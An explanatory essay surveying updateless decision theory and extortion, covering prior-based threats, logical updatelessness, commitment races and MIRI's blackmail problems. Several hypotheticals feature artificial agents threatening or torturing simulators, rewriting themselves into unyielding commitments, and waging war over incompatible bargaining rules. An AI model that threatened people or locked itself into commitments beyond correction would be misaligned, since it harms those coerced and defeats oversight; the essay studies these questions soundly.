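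The two sides also disagree about which tests are fair. According to Arbital, a problem is fair to an updateless theory if the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs it never receives. For a theory that takes predictions into account but updates, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the input it actually received. The coin case is fair by the first standard, and an agent that refuses fails it. It is unfair by the second, because the punishment on heads depends on how the agent would respond to tails, which it never sees if the coin lands heads.

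None of this explains what the agent on tails still has to gain. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that the real disagreement is about this, and that defenders of FDT need a claim about reality that they usually leave unstated. It offers three ways to make sense of refusing a blackmailer who has already made his threat. There may be other branches of reality where the agent's policy protects its counterparts. Refusing may instead make the present situation impossible, so that something else happened all along. Or the agent may be an abstract computation that the blackmailer consulted before he acted.

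Only the first and third of these help in the coin case. The second doesn't, because refusing on tails is consistent with the coin having landed tails, so it cannot make the present situation impossible. The first helps because, if a heads world exists, somebody in it really does lose $1,000,000. The third helps because, if the agent is the computation itself, the predictor on heads is consulting that same agent. Somebody who accepts neither claim could still say that they simply care about what happens in unreal worlds. The essay dismisses this as a formal trick, on the ground that nobody cares about what they don't at some level believe is real.

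In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai notes that his original proposal was open about this. It treats the agent as a program with preferences about how other programs run and about abstract mathematical objects, and he suggested assuming by default that all such objects may exist. For someone who believes that, an agent who sees the coin land tails learns only which part of reality it is in, without ruling anything out. Someone who thinks there is one world would say that the agent on tails has spent $1,000 following a plan that no longer serves its purpose.

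### How far back the prior goes

Defenders can also say that the 1% in the first example was a bad prior. At these stakes, a threat works only if the threatener's prior probability is above one in a thousand, which is high for an agent that punishes people for what they do in worlds where it doesn't exist. A sensible prior also includes agents that would punish giving in, and the two threats at least partly cancel.

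This answer is good if there is a good prior to use. But an agent keeps learning, so its prior depends on how far back in its life it looks. Suppose it assigned the threatener a probability of 1% last year and had lowered this to one in ten thousand by last week. The agent pays if it uses last year's prior but refuses if it uses last week's, under which refusing costs $100 on average.

Using an earlier prior may make things worse. An adult who has left a religion that threatens apostates with hell might have to keep obeying it if they judged policies by their childhood beliefs. A more recent prior is safer against old threats, but an agent whose prior is only a moment old has already updated on the full box in front of it, so it takes the extra $1,000 and loses the gains described above.

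In the coin case, the moment before the toss seems like the natural starting point only because the puzzle supplies it. A real target might learn of the predictor's scheme and the result of the toss at the same time. It would then never have known of the scheme while believing the coin could land either way, which is the state of belief the theory requires it to judge from. To construct that state, it would have to decide what to forget and what to keep, and the theory gives no rule for that. *Open-minded updatelessness*, which proposes revising the prior when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, lists how to set priors among the conceptual issues it doesn't address in detail.

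A very broad prior does not solve the problem. To be able to learn about almost any world, an agent needs a prior that gives some weight to a huge range of hypotheses. Some of these will contain beings that reward or punish it for what it does in quite different worlds. An updating agent discards such hypotheses as evidence comes in, but an updateless one can keep acting on them forever if the stakes are high enough and no other hypothesis gives it an opposing incentive. A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an agent cannot both learn and be perfectly "priorist", because learning means eventually moving to something like a posterior, while a priorist stays tied to the counterfactual world forever.

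Suppose the predictor comes back every week with the same threat about the same toss, each time with another $1,000,000 at stake on heads. The target still judges each payment from the same prior, so each looks as good as the first. After a year it has paid $52,000, even though it knew all along that the coin had landed tails.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* works through one way of limiting such payments, using the friendly version of the puzzle. The agent starts with $500, and the predictor asks for $100 five times over a single coin toss. Each time the agent agrees, its counterpart in the heads world gains $10,000. An agent that maximises expected money by the prior agrees all five times and ends up with nothing on tails. The proposal instead treats the two worlds as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of their final wealth, a standard solution in bargaining theory. Agreeing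 twice gives the highest product, with $20,500 in the heads world and $300 in the tails world. This partly protects the world that pays from the one that benefits. How much it would protect against a threat depends on what each world could expect without a bargain, which a threatener would try to influence.

Another approach is to assume that events in one world depend only to a limited extent on what the agent does in others. The essay compares this to the assumption, common in learning theory, that an environment contains no traps from which an agent can't recover. Limited dependence is not obviously true of the real world, but the essay suggests that assuming it is partly justified because an agent with finite powers can believe in only finitely many connections between worlds at a time.

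### Facts the agent has proved

The evidence so far has been about coins and empty regions. An agent also learns by calculating, and it is unclear whether an updateless agent should set aside what it learns that way too. Doing so is called logical updatelessness.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses an early version of the problem, which it credits to Dai. The predictor uses the parity of the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. The agent must fix its decision algorithm while it can't calculate the digit and considers odd and even equally likely, but it will be able to calculate the digit by the time it has to pay. The post concludes that the agent probably wants to write an algorithm that pays even when given a proof of the digit's parity. Threats work the same way. If the predictor would inflict a $1,000,000 loss if the digit were odd, a logically updateless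 agent that has proved the digit is even still compares an expected payment of $500 with an expected loss of $500,000, and pays.

Logical updatelessness matters especially for inferred threats, because a target discovers them by reasoning. Suppose the target starts by giving some distant threatener a 1% chance of existing, then proves that no such agent could exist. If it updates on proofs, the threat is gone. If it is updateless about logic as well, and the threatener is the kind that punishes refusal even after such a proof, the target still has to compare $10,000 with $1,000, so the proof doesn't free it from the threat.

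The metaphysical defence of paying is also much weaker here. In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai says that setting aside empirical evidence fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but that supposing impossible worlds exist too seems to make no sense. Another commenter points to Martín Soto's 2023 draft *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which has an appendix on this apparent impossibility.

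The difficulty is also practical. With a real coin, a predictor can run the agent's algorithm, feed it the observation "tails" and see what it does, all without contradiction. But if the event is a digit of pi, the algorithm might calculate the digit itself and find that what the predictor told it is false. To prevent this, the predictor would have to alter the part of the agent's reasoning that calculates the digit, and nobody has a principled way to identify that part.

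Formal work has met the same obstacle. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* studies agents built on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. The agent knows a bit b, which is 0 or 1, but the predictor, though otherwise far more powerful, does not. The agent can take $5 or $10. When b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the $5 when b is 0. An agent that has already worked out that b is 0 compares only the two amounts and takes the $10, so it forfeits the large reward when b is 1. *Doubts about Updatelessness* uses the digit-of-pi problem to raise doubt that full updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial kind that an agent gets by selecting policies.

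One could let the agent think for a while, fix its policy, and ignore whatever it works out afterwards, but then someone has to decide how long it should think. If it stops too early, it may choose a terrible policy out of ignorance, yet it may have reasons to stop early, such as wanting to commit before others do. If it thinks for too long, it will learn the facts it wanted to set aside.

A simpler compromise is to update on logic but not on observations. Dai says that the early versions of UDT do this, and that his later attempt to change it was not very satisfying. The commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also favours keeping to the prior about physics but learning about logic. Such an agent would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit of pi, and would disregard a threatener it had proved impossible. It would still pay in the coin case and give up the large reward in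 the example with the bit b. Observation and logic are also sometimes hard to separate. An agent that reads the millionth digit off a calculator's display has both made an observation and learnt a mathematical fact, and whether it pays depends on which it takes itself to have done.

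## How early commitments expose an agent to the commitments of others

An agent that sets evidence aside has to fix its policy at some point in its reasoning, and so do the agents it may deal with. Each can gain by committing before it learns what the others will do, even if it hasn't yet thought enough to choose well. People on LessWrong have discussed versions of this problem since 2009, and *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) presents it as a general argument.

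### Why agents race to commit

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. They respond to a bad choice in the same way whether it arose through bad luck or because somebody set out to create it. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they will give in to credible threats. They give in because, once a threat exists, doing so has better consequences than refusing.

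Concern for reputation often keeps consequentialist agents from giving in to threats. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully invites more demands, so a consequentialist child may refuse. But the agent gives in if the threatened damage is large enough to outweigh the harm to its reputation, or if few others will learn of it doing so.

Among such agents, whoever commits first has a large advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. An extortionist gains in the same way by committing to carry out its threat, and a potential victim gains by committing to refuse before the extortionist has committed.

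Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, all based on what the agent understands at the time. Thinking longer about game theory and what other agents' algorithms do would improve these commitments, but it also makes the agent more likely to discover that others have already made theirs. The pressure to commit early is greatest when agents interact only by predicting each other. Others are then in effect watching the agent think, so it can't bluff.

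An agent that becomes updateless still makes threats and gives in to them. Kokotajlo explained in a later comment that the agent acts on the beliefs it held when it fixed its policy, making demands of those it believed would yield and giving in to demands it believed others had already settled on.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligent agents may not wait even if they see the danger, because each does better by committing a little sooner, though all would do better if they learned more first. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass, which makes a pot of money grow, or to take the larger share and end the game. Both do better if they let the pot grow for a while, but each gains by taking it just before the other does. He presented these claims as vague and weakly held. He also recalled deciding to be updateless from the moment he first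 heard of the idea, and later being glad that he had no way to bind himself.

### Logical order

In this argument, one agent comes "first" in logical order if it settles its policy without having worked out the other's, while the other settles its policy after working out the first agent's. This order depends on where each agent settles its policy in its own line of reasoning, not on clock time. It can therefore hold between two agents that can never exchange a signal, and an agent born a thousand years after another may come first.

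Suppose the distant agent from the earlier example thinks briefly, concludes that nearly anyone would rather pay $1,000 than suffer $1,000,000 in damage, and settles on the policy "always threaten, and punish every refusal". It hasn't considered any particular target.

One target, still deciding what to do, models the distant agent closely enough to learn that the agent has already committed to its threat without considering how this target would respond. Refusing can't deter an agent that never took refusal into account, so the target pays $1,000 rather than lose $1,000,000. The distant agent gets what it wants even though the target has reasoned for longer and more carefully.

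Another target committed to "never pay" early, before it had thought about distant agents. If the distant agent had predicted this before choosing its own policy, it would have seen that threatening the target was pointless and left it alone. But the distant agent also committed without knowing the other's policy, so neither came first. It now predicts a refusal and, as its policy requires, destroys the $1,000,000.

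An agent that commits early to refusing is therefore betting that the threatener will learn of the refusal before committing to the threat. With these stakes, and a threatener that certainly exists, the bet is worth making only if the chance that the threatener committed without knowing about the refusal is below one in a thousand. The threatener also takes a risk. If it gains $1,000 from each target that pays and spends $4,000 punishing each one that refuses, threatening everyone is worthwhile only if more than 80% of targets pay.

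Each agent might try to avoid the gamble by working out the other's policy before choosing its own. They can't both fully simulate each other, because each simulation would have to contain the other and neither would finish. At least one has to stop and choose its policy with incomplete information about the other's.

A CDT agent ignores inferred threats, so it has no reason to join a commitment race over them. It can still enter one over delivered threats, because a commitment that others see has ordinary causal effects.

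### Learning about others and being unmoved by them

Martín Soto argues that commitment races come from a trade-off that agents can't fully escape. An agent that learns about others can respond to them better, but the more its actions depend on what it learns, the more those others can steer it.

In Soto's version of Chicken, each player either acts aggressively or holds back, and both suffer badly if both are aggressive. A player could wait to see what the other does and be aggressive only if the other holds back. This strategy never leads to conflict. But an opponent who learns of it will be aggressive, even if it was wary before, because it now knows it will get its way. If the player had instead committed to aggression whatever happened, the opponent might have held back.

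A player can also learn about its opponent without seeing any move. Thinking about what the opponent might do is a rough simulation of it, and just thinking about the game's incentives can be informative. A player that notices this may decide to stop thinking and commit to aggression right away, because if it discovered that the opponent had already committed to aggression, it would want to yield.

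An example with payoffs that are not Soto's shows when an agent's prior favors committing to aggression. Suppose a player gets $10 if it alone is aggressive and nothing if only the other is. Each gets $5 if both hold back and loses $100 if both are aggressive. A player that is 96% sure the other will hold back expects $5.60 from aggression and $4.80 from holding back, so it commits to aggression. If both players start with that belief, each loses $100. A player that is only 90% sure expects to lose $1 from aggression and gain $4.50 from holding back, so two such players both hold back and get $5 each.

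Neither UDT nor FDT rules out conflict between players that both commit to acting aggressively. If the players knew that they reasoned in exactly the same way, each would see that acting aggressively would make conflict certain, and both would hold back, as the twins do in the prisoner's dilemma. Players that reason differently, or don't know how alike they are, can't rely on this. Soto points out that an FDT agent can fall into a commitment race as easily as any other if its beliefs at the time favour committing without further thought.

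Soto argues that an agent can't solve this problem by learning everything and only then deciding which information to use. That decision would itself depend on everything the agent has learnt, so others could still steer it. If the decision doesn't depend on what the agent has learnt, the agent is being updateless about that information.

He also doubts that competition would favour agents that commit early. Such agents resemble gamblers who maximise their expected winnings by staking everything on each favourable bet, and most of those gamblers end up ruined. But agents that always adapt to others may be exploited until they have little left, and he leaves open which kind would last longer.

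### Clashes between incompatible commitments

Agents can also harm each other when they all intend to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that think for a while about commitment races and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its standard. Years later they meet, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

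The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. The two often agree, but they differ when, for example, two agents have $100 to divide and one of them can use no more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives about $67 to the agent that could use the whole sum and $33 to the other. If each agent holds to the solution that favours it, their claims total about $117, and each thinks the other is bullying it.

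A policy of refusing extortion runs the same risk, because it depends on a definition of extortion. An agent that defines extortion too broadly will punish or refuse offers that others made in good faith, while one that defines it too narrowly will give in to some demands it should have refused.

Soto thinks differences of this kind are hard to avoid, because no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine which information it should respond to. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore settle on incompatible policies. *Open-minded updatelessness* notes that a young agent's prior may be arbitrary, or may follow from principles the agent would reject on reflection, which is one reason for letting agents revisit their commitments.

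Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As an agent becomes more capable, it finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of itself. He thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

### Whether updateless agents need to race

Yudkowsky objects that updateless agents have no reason to fear information. In his view, an updateless agent that learns something reacts as its earlier self would have wanted it to. If its policy is to refuse even a threatener that nothing can deter, it can safely study the threatener, because learning that the threatener can't be deterred won't make it give in. At worst, it can always do what it would have done without the information. A commenter concluded that updateless agents should never be in commitment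 races, since a race requires agents that would be worse off if they knew what the others had done.

Soto largely accepts this description of updatelessness and admits he exaggerated when he portrayed an updateless agent as scared to learn. A well-designed updateless agent decides in advance which information its actions will depend on. But it has to decide this from its prior, possibly after very little thought, and it may decide badly. The pressure to commit early then applies to that decision.

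Another commenter argued that neither of two updateless agents can decide first, because each is an algorithm with a fixed output and only discovers what it was always going to do when it calculates its decision. Soto replied that neither agent knows these outputs while it is still calculating. An agent has a reason to be aggressive if it believes that this makes the other more likely to yield, perhaps because the other is simulating it.

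Yudkowsky's point helps the target that kept thinking only if its policy was to refuse. A target whose prior favoured giving in would still give in, even if it were unafraid of information.

Yudkowsky also describes how an agent might respond to an opponent that has committed first. In the ultimatum game, two players have $10 to divide, and neither gets anything if one rejects the other's terms. A player who considers $5 fair and faces a demand for $6 should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, so it would have done at least as well by asking for $5, however early it committed to asking for $6. Under this policy, the responder expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by always accepting.

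A critic replied that an opponent can apply the same method to ideas of fairness, punishing others according to how far their idea of a fair share differs from its own. This gives them a reason to adopt its idea. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent agents would refuse to reward attempts to outdo them in this way. The critic agreed that an agent could be built like this, but saw no reason to think that most would be. The refusal itself reflects a view about fairness, which agents that start from different beliefs may not share.

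### Whether there is time to think

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) disputes the claim that agents must commit in a hurry. It imagines a civilisation that simulates an artificial agent that wants only paperclips. The simulated agent warns that it also exists elsewhere, will one day simulate its observers, and will torture them if they don't make paperclips. The civilisation checks the agent's code, finds that the threat is sincere, and complies. According to the post, the civilisation should have bound itself, before running the simulation, to refuse all threats.

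On this account, an agent can take its time. It has to commit before it learns another agent's commitment by simulating it, and before its own reasoning becomes too long and computationally demanding for others to follow, but neither deadline is close. The post argues that the agents that win commitment races in thought experiments by committing almost without thinking are either as stupid as rocks or the creations of cleverer agents. If they are creations, the real dealings are with their creators.

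A commenter on Kokotajlo's post had earlier made a similar suggestion about Chicken, that a driver who puts on a blindfold cannot be influenced by seeing the other driver throw out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the blindfold. Drivers who wear one are committing to act on their prior beliefs, so two drivers who each expect the other to back down can still crash.

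The 2025 post accepts that agents that commit without looking may make incompatible demands, and proposes a way to limit the damage. Two agents divide a pie, and each commits in advance to a share. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus a further 0.5% of the pie from the other's share for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's losses lead it to destroy more, but the amounts shrink and both end up with 47%.

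This works well only when the claims overlap slightly. If both agents claimed 60% and followed the same rule, each would end up with 20%, and if both claimed two-thirds, nothing would be left. The further punishment stops agents from making large claims at no risk. Without it, an agent that claimed 70% against an opponent that claimed 51% would still get 49%, the same as if it had claimed only 49%. The rule also needs punishments that grow with the size of the disagreement, so it doesn't help against an extortionist that has already committed to destroying everything at the first refusal.

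A day after publishing the post, its author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine another accurately enough to be threatened while still working out its own commitment. Three days later they described what might be a fatal flaw. An agent that plans to refuse all threats could add an exception for any opponent that made an unconditional demand before realising that the exception existed. This would avoid a damaging conflict with such opponents, and it doesn't seem to encourage them, since it covers only those it didn't influence. But if agents add this exception, an opponent that commits without thinking does well, so the race to commit first returns.

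In the comments, another participant gave a different reason for refusing: it punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding, even if the agent that made the decision has since turned itself into something as unresponsive as a rock. The participant argued that this tactic can't protect such agents for long, because once enough rocks have this origin, others will suspect all of them and refuse. The post's author thought this might be right, but noted that it requires the refusal to influence agents too simple to simulate the refusing agent. They suggested that this might be possible if a complex agent's decisions are built from simpler algorithms that a less capable mind can imagine. If so, the agent that made a hasty threat may have taken the refusal into account.

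### Whether a decision theory can settle it

Kokotajlo came to doubt that any simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or UDT would do well among many different agents that learn about each other and make commitments over a long period. He thought most humans might do better than the best such algorithm. He suggested giving agents a general rule against being exploited, which they would apply to their own plans and refine over time. Such a rule could stop a threatener from profiting, but Kokotajlo accepted that it wouldn't protect a target from a threatener that had already committed to punishing refusal. He also suggested that an agent put off thinking in detail about hostile agents until it understands commitment races better.

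*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists commitment races among the major problems that UDT has revealed. Dai writes that the problem extends into logical time, and that nobody has a clear way to make the most obvious remedy, logical updatelessness, work. He is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. Elsewhere he has said that he is less confident than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Everyone might just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or there might be some mixture of racing and cooperating.

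In the comments on Dai's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that no decision theory could do best against every opponent. In Chicken, any sane theory swerves against a rock that always goes straight. If an ideal theory existed and led to a single outcome in every game, two agents that followed it would have to treat each other symmetrically, perhaps by flipping a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against one of these agents than the other agent would.

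In Kosoy's own unfinished proposal, agents begin by demanding the best outcome they could hope for and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can guarantee what its members ask. An agent that lowers its demands slowly gets more when it faces one that lowers them quickly. But if their speeds are too different, they may fail to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. The speed depends partly on the agent's prior, which she considers unavoidably subjective. Dai said he would find that answer unsatisfying.

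Kokotajlo is more hopeful than Dai about how agents would behave in practice. He notes that most people would pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it, and he expects advanced artificial agents to manage conflict at least as well as humans do. Dai replies that people also give in to empty threats, such as the threat of hell, and that artificial agents may learn to do the same from them. He adds that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working, whereas an acausal extortionist could demand that its victims build an artificial agent loyal to it and hand over everything they have.

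## The reply that the same features make refusal credible

An extortionist that demands everything its victims have, like the one Dai imagines, profits only if they give in. Defenders of UDT and FDT argue that agents following these theories would usually refuse, and that threateners would know this and leave them alone. On this view, the features that seem to expose these agents protect them. Others can predict such an agent, so they know it would refuse. It judges policies by its prior, so the arrival of a threat doesn't change its choice. And it behaves as if it had committed itself earlier, so it isn't tempted to give in to limit its losses.

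The argument rests mainly on blackmail problems from two papers by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In these problems, the blackmailer sends the agent a threat, and CDT agents pay, so defenders also use the problems to argue that CDT agents are the easier targets.

### Refusing as a policy

Soares and Fallenstein describe the simplest case, which they call counterfactual blackmail. As in XOR blackmail, an honest researcher has obtained a rich artificial agent's source code and can predict the agent perfectly. This time she has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus does nothing for a day after its release, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $100 million within that day. She is very risk-averse, so she releases it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

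A CDT agent that learns of the release has to choose between losing $100 million and losing $150 million, so it pays. The researcher can work this out from its code, and so she releases the virus. An agent that selects policies makes its comparison from a point before the release:

| Policy on seeing the virus | What the researcher does | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | $100 million |
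| Refuse | Keeps the virus to herself | Nothing |

It chooses to refuse, and it would still refuse if it ever did see the virus.

In this case the agent gains by setting evidence aside. Paying looks sensible only once the virus is out, and an agent that chooses by its prior doesn't update on the release. Soares and Fallenstein say such an agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the researcher's prediction. The researcher has to predict how the agent would respond to a release before she decides whether to release the virus, so that response affects her decision even if she never does. The same disregard for evidence made an updateless agent pay $1,000 in the coin case, where the predictor punished refusal whether or not she expected to be paid.

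A CDT agent can also see the advantage of refusing if it thinks about the problem early enough. If it were asked to design an agent to face this researcher, it would design one that refuses, and it would pay to bind itself before she obtained its code. Soares and Fallenstein accept that an agent using a version of CDT that selects policies would refuse too. From a standpoint before the theft, the agent's policy is one of the causes of the researcher's prediction, so the agent doesn't need to count subjunctive dependence to refuse.

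### Blackmail from an old copy of the code

Soares and Fallenstein then change the timing and call the new problem retro blackmail. The researcher now obtains the agent's original source code, and the agent then has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows about this chance and takes it into account in her prediction. The sums are the same as before.

The agent would do best to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. From the original code, the researcher would deduce that this agent was going to make itself unable to pay, and she wouldn't release the virus. A CDT agent turns the opportunity down. It treats what the researcher's copy does as a fact that its own choice can't affect, and compares the losses like this:

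| | The copy rewrites itself, so no virus | The copy doesn't, so the virus is out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites itself to refuse | Nothing | $150 million |
| The agent stays as it is | Nothing | $100 million |

If the copy rewrites itself, the agent's own choice makes no difference. If the copy doesn't, the agent will face the virus anyway and will be better off able to pay. Staying as it is therefore never costs the agent more, and it costs less if the copy also stays as it is. A CDT agent might spend money to avoid being rewritten. If it is certain that the copy will stay as it is, it expects that being unable to pay would cost it $50 million, so Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it could pay $49 million to prevent its own rewrite and still think itself better off. If it gives probability p to the copy staying as it is, it would pay up to p × $50 million.

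An agent that counts subjunctive dependence doesn't think all four cells are possible. The copy has the same code and will face the same choice, so it will reach the same conclusion. That leaves the top left cell, where the agent loses nothing, and the bottom right, where it loses $100 million, so the agent rewrites itself. If it has no chance to do so, it refuses anyway, for the same reason.

A predictor's choice can be linked to the agent's even if the two reason differently. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that the predictor may use a quite different decision function that takes the agent's function as an input.

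Whether a CDT agent would fix its weakness by rewriting itself can depend on when it gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein show this with an agent that is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copy is made, it will become a cooperator, because this causes both players to cooperate. If it can only do so after the copying, it will decline, even though its goals are the same, because it now thinks its choice can't affect the copy's.

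A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at some time t therefore builds a successor that always does what causal reasoning at time t would have recommended. This successor does well in problems that begin after t, because predictors who study it after t see the effects of the rewrite. In problems that began before t, such as retro blackmail, it does as badly as the original. The agent would turn down the protective change even if it were offered before the theft, because none of the agent's choices causally affect what the original code does when someone else runs it.

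The CDT agent could ignore the distant extortionist because it made the same assumption of independence. That assumption costs it $100 million when the modeller can also send a message and a virus.

This result assumes that the agent chooses after the code exists. A Barnett agent, which counts its policy as a cause of the prediction, could presumably refuse the retro blackmailer on causal grounds alone.

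### Refusal by proof

Soares and Fallenstein also described an algorithm that refuses the retro blackmailer without anyone having to draw it a graph of logical dependences. The algorithm takes descriptions of the environment and the agent, a list of possible outcomes ordered from best to worst, and a list of policies. It starts with the best outcome and goes through the policies in turn, searching for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the outcome follows if the agent adopts the policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it moves to the next outcome.

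In retro blackmail, the possible outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150, and the policies are "pay" and "refuse". The algorithm starts with 0 and looks for a proof that "pay" leads to it. No such proof exists, because an agent that pays gets the demand and loses money. The algorithm then tries "refuse". If the agent refuses, the instance of it that the researcher runs refuses too, so she never releases the virus. The algorithm finds a proof that "refuse" leads to 0 and adopts that policy without checking the other outcomes.

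A weakness of the method is that if the algorithm could prove that the agent will not adopt some policy, it could also prove that adopting that policy leads to the best outcome, because a false statement implies everything. An agent that runs the algorithm on itself avoids this problem, provided arithmetic is consistent. If it proved that it would not adopt a policy, it would then adopt that policy, so no such proof can exist.

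No real machine could run the algorithm, because doing so requires determining whether proofs exist, with no limit on their length. The algorithm also requires certainty about each policy's consequences, so it cannot handle cases where the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a UDT agent gives in where one might hope it would refuse. A person and an agent that can simulate that person each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that UDT agents are very good predictors and writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee it. The agent does, and writes 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets the smaller share. Unlike the blackmailer in the earlier cases, who works out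 how the agent would respond to a demand before deciding what to do, the person in this game chooses 9 without examining the agent in any detail, so the agent has no prediction to influence by refusing.

### Mistakes and the price of refusing

Yudkowsky and Soares adapted counterfactual blackmail into a problem they call mechanical blackmail, and used it to work out what happens when the blackmailer is fallible. The blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent, and has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself, and it stops only if the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and running it automatically sends the agent a letter.

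CDT and EDT agents pay when they receive the letter. An FDT agent considers what would follow from each output its decision function could give for the input "letter". If the output is "pay", the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she almost certainly doesn't, and the agent loses nothing. The FDT agent therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer can predict this, it usually receives no letter.

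Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. A policy of paying still costs $1,000 every time. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000 whenever she makes this mistake:

| Chance that a refuser gets the letter by mistake | Expected loss from refusing | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | Refuses |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | Is indifferent |
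| 0.11% | $1,100 | Pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares write that the agent refuses if the chance of error is 0.09%, because the expected loss of $900 is less than the $1,000 payment. They also write that it pays if the chance is 0.011%, but by their own arithmetic it should refuse then too, since the expected loss would be only $110. They probably meant 0.11%.

At an error rate of 0.09%, if the blackmailer considers 10,000 agents that all refuse, she mistakenly sends the letter to about nine of them, who lose $9 million between them. If all 10,000 paid, they would lose $10 million. The nine who get the letter know that the blackmailer has made a mistake about them and that paying would save each of them $999,000. They refuse all the same, because an FDT agent counts the cases where its refusal prevented a letter. (Schwarz thinks that an agent in their position should simply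 pay.)

The calculation generalises. Let m be the chance that a threatener mistakenly threatens an agent whose policy is to refuse. If a policy of paying always brings the threat, an FDT agent refuses when

m × e × D < c

In mechanical blackmail, the execution probability e is 1 because only the agent can stop the program. A CDT agent that has already received the letter in effect sets m to 1, because it takes the threat's arrival as given.

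When e is 1, an FDT agent refuses as long as m is below c/D. In counterfactual blackmail that ratio is two-thirds, so the agent would refuse even if the researcher misjudged 60% of refusers. In mechanical blackmail it is one in a thousand, so a blackmailer who was right 99% of the time, like the predictor in Newcomb's problem, could collect $1,000 from an FDT agent. Refusing would cost the agent $10,000 on average, while paying would cost at most $1,000, or $990 if the blackmailer also missed one payer in a hundred.

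Refusal therefore protects these agents best against large demands backed by damage of a similar size, and least against small demands backed by enormous damage, the kind that made giving in to the distant agent seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares say in their overview that FDT agents "resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas", but their example supports this only for blackmailers who seldom threaten refusers by mistake.

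The blackmailer's interests somewhat improve the agent's prospects, because she loses $1,000,000 each time she threatens someone who refuses and gains only $1,000 from each payer. Suppose at least half of her possible targets are refusers. Any error rate high enough to make an FDT agent pay would then make her lose more to refusers than she collected from payers, so she would do better to threaten nobody. If nearly all her targets pay, she can still profit despite her mistakes, and an FDT agent may do better to pay as well.

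### Acting as if already committed

Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, CDT and EDT agents would pay for a binding commitment to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that refusing is the better policy even by its critics' standards. They also object to relying on such commitments, because an agent has to foresee each problem and may have to spend resources preparing for it. An FDT agent needs no such preparation, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

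This removes the temptation to pay that commitments are supposed to guard against. A CDT agent that has merely resolved to refuse will abandon the resolution when the letter arrives, because paying then costs less. The blackmailer can predict that too. An FDT agent chooses by the same method before and after the letter arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it wouldn't want to rewrite itself into a CDT agent just long enough to pay, because an agent inclined to do that would attract more letters.

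Yudkowsky's point that updateless agents have no reason to fear information applies here. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, EDT agents would pay for a blindfold to keep themselves from taking the extra $1,000. CDT agents could similarly gain by having someone block their mail before the researcher examined their code. An FDT agent needs neither precaution, because it can read the letter and still refuse.

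Refusing a perfect blackmailer also seems to make no sense because she never sends letters to refusers, so an agent that holds a letter and refuses is in a situation that can't occur. Soares addresses this sort of puzzle in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous correspondent. He argues that a predictor has to imagine the agent in various situations before she knows which of them are possible. If the agent would refuse in the imagined situation where it holds the letter, that situation contradicts her accuracy, so she can't bring it about. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". The agent never has to refuse an actual threat, because its disposition to refuse keeps the threat from being made.

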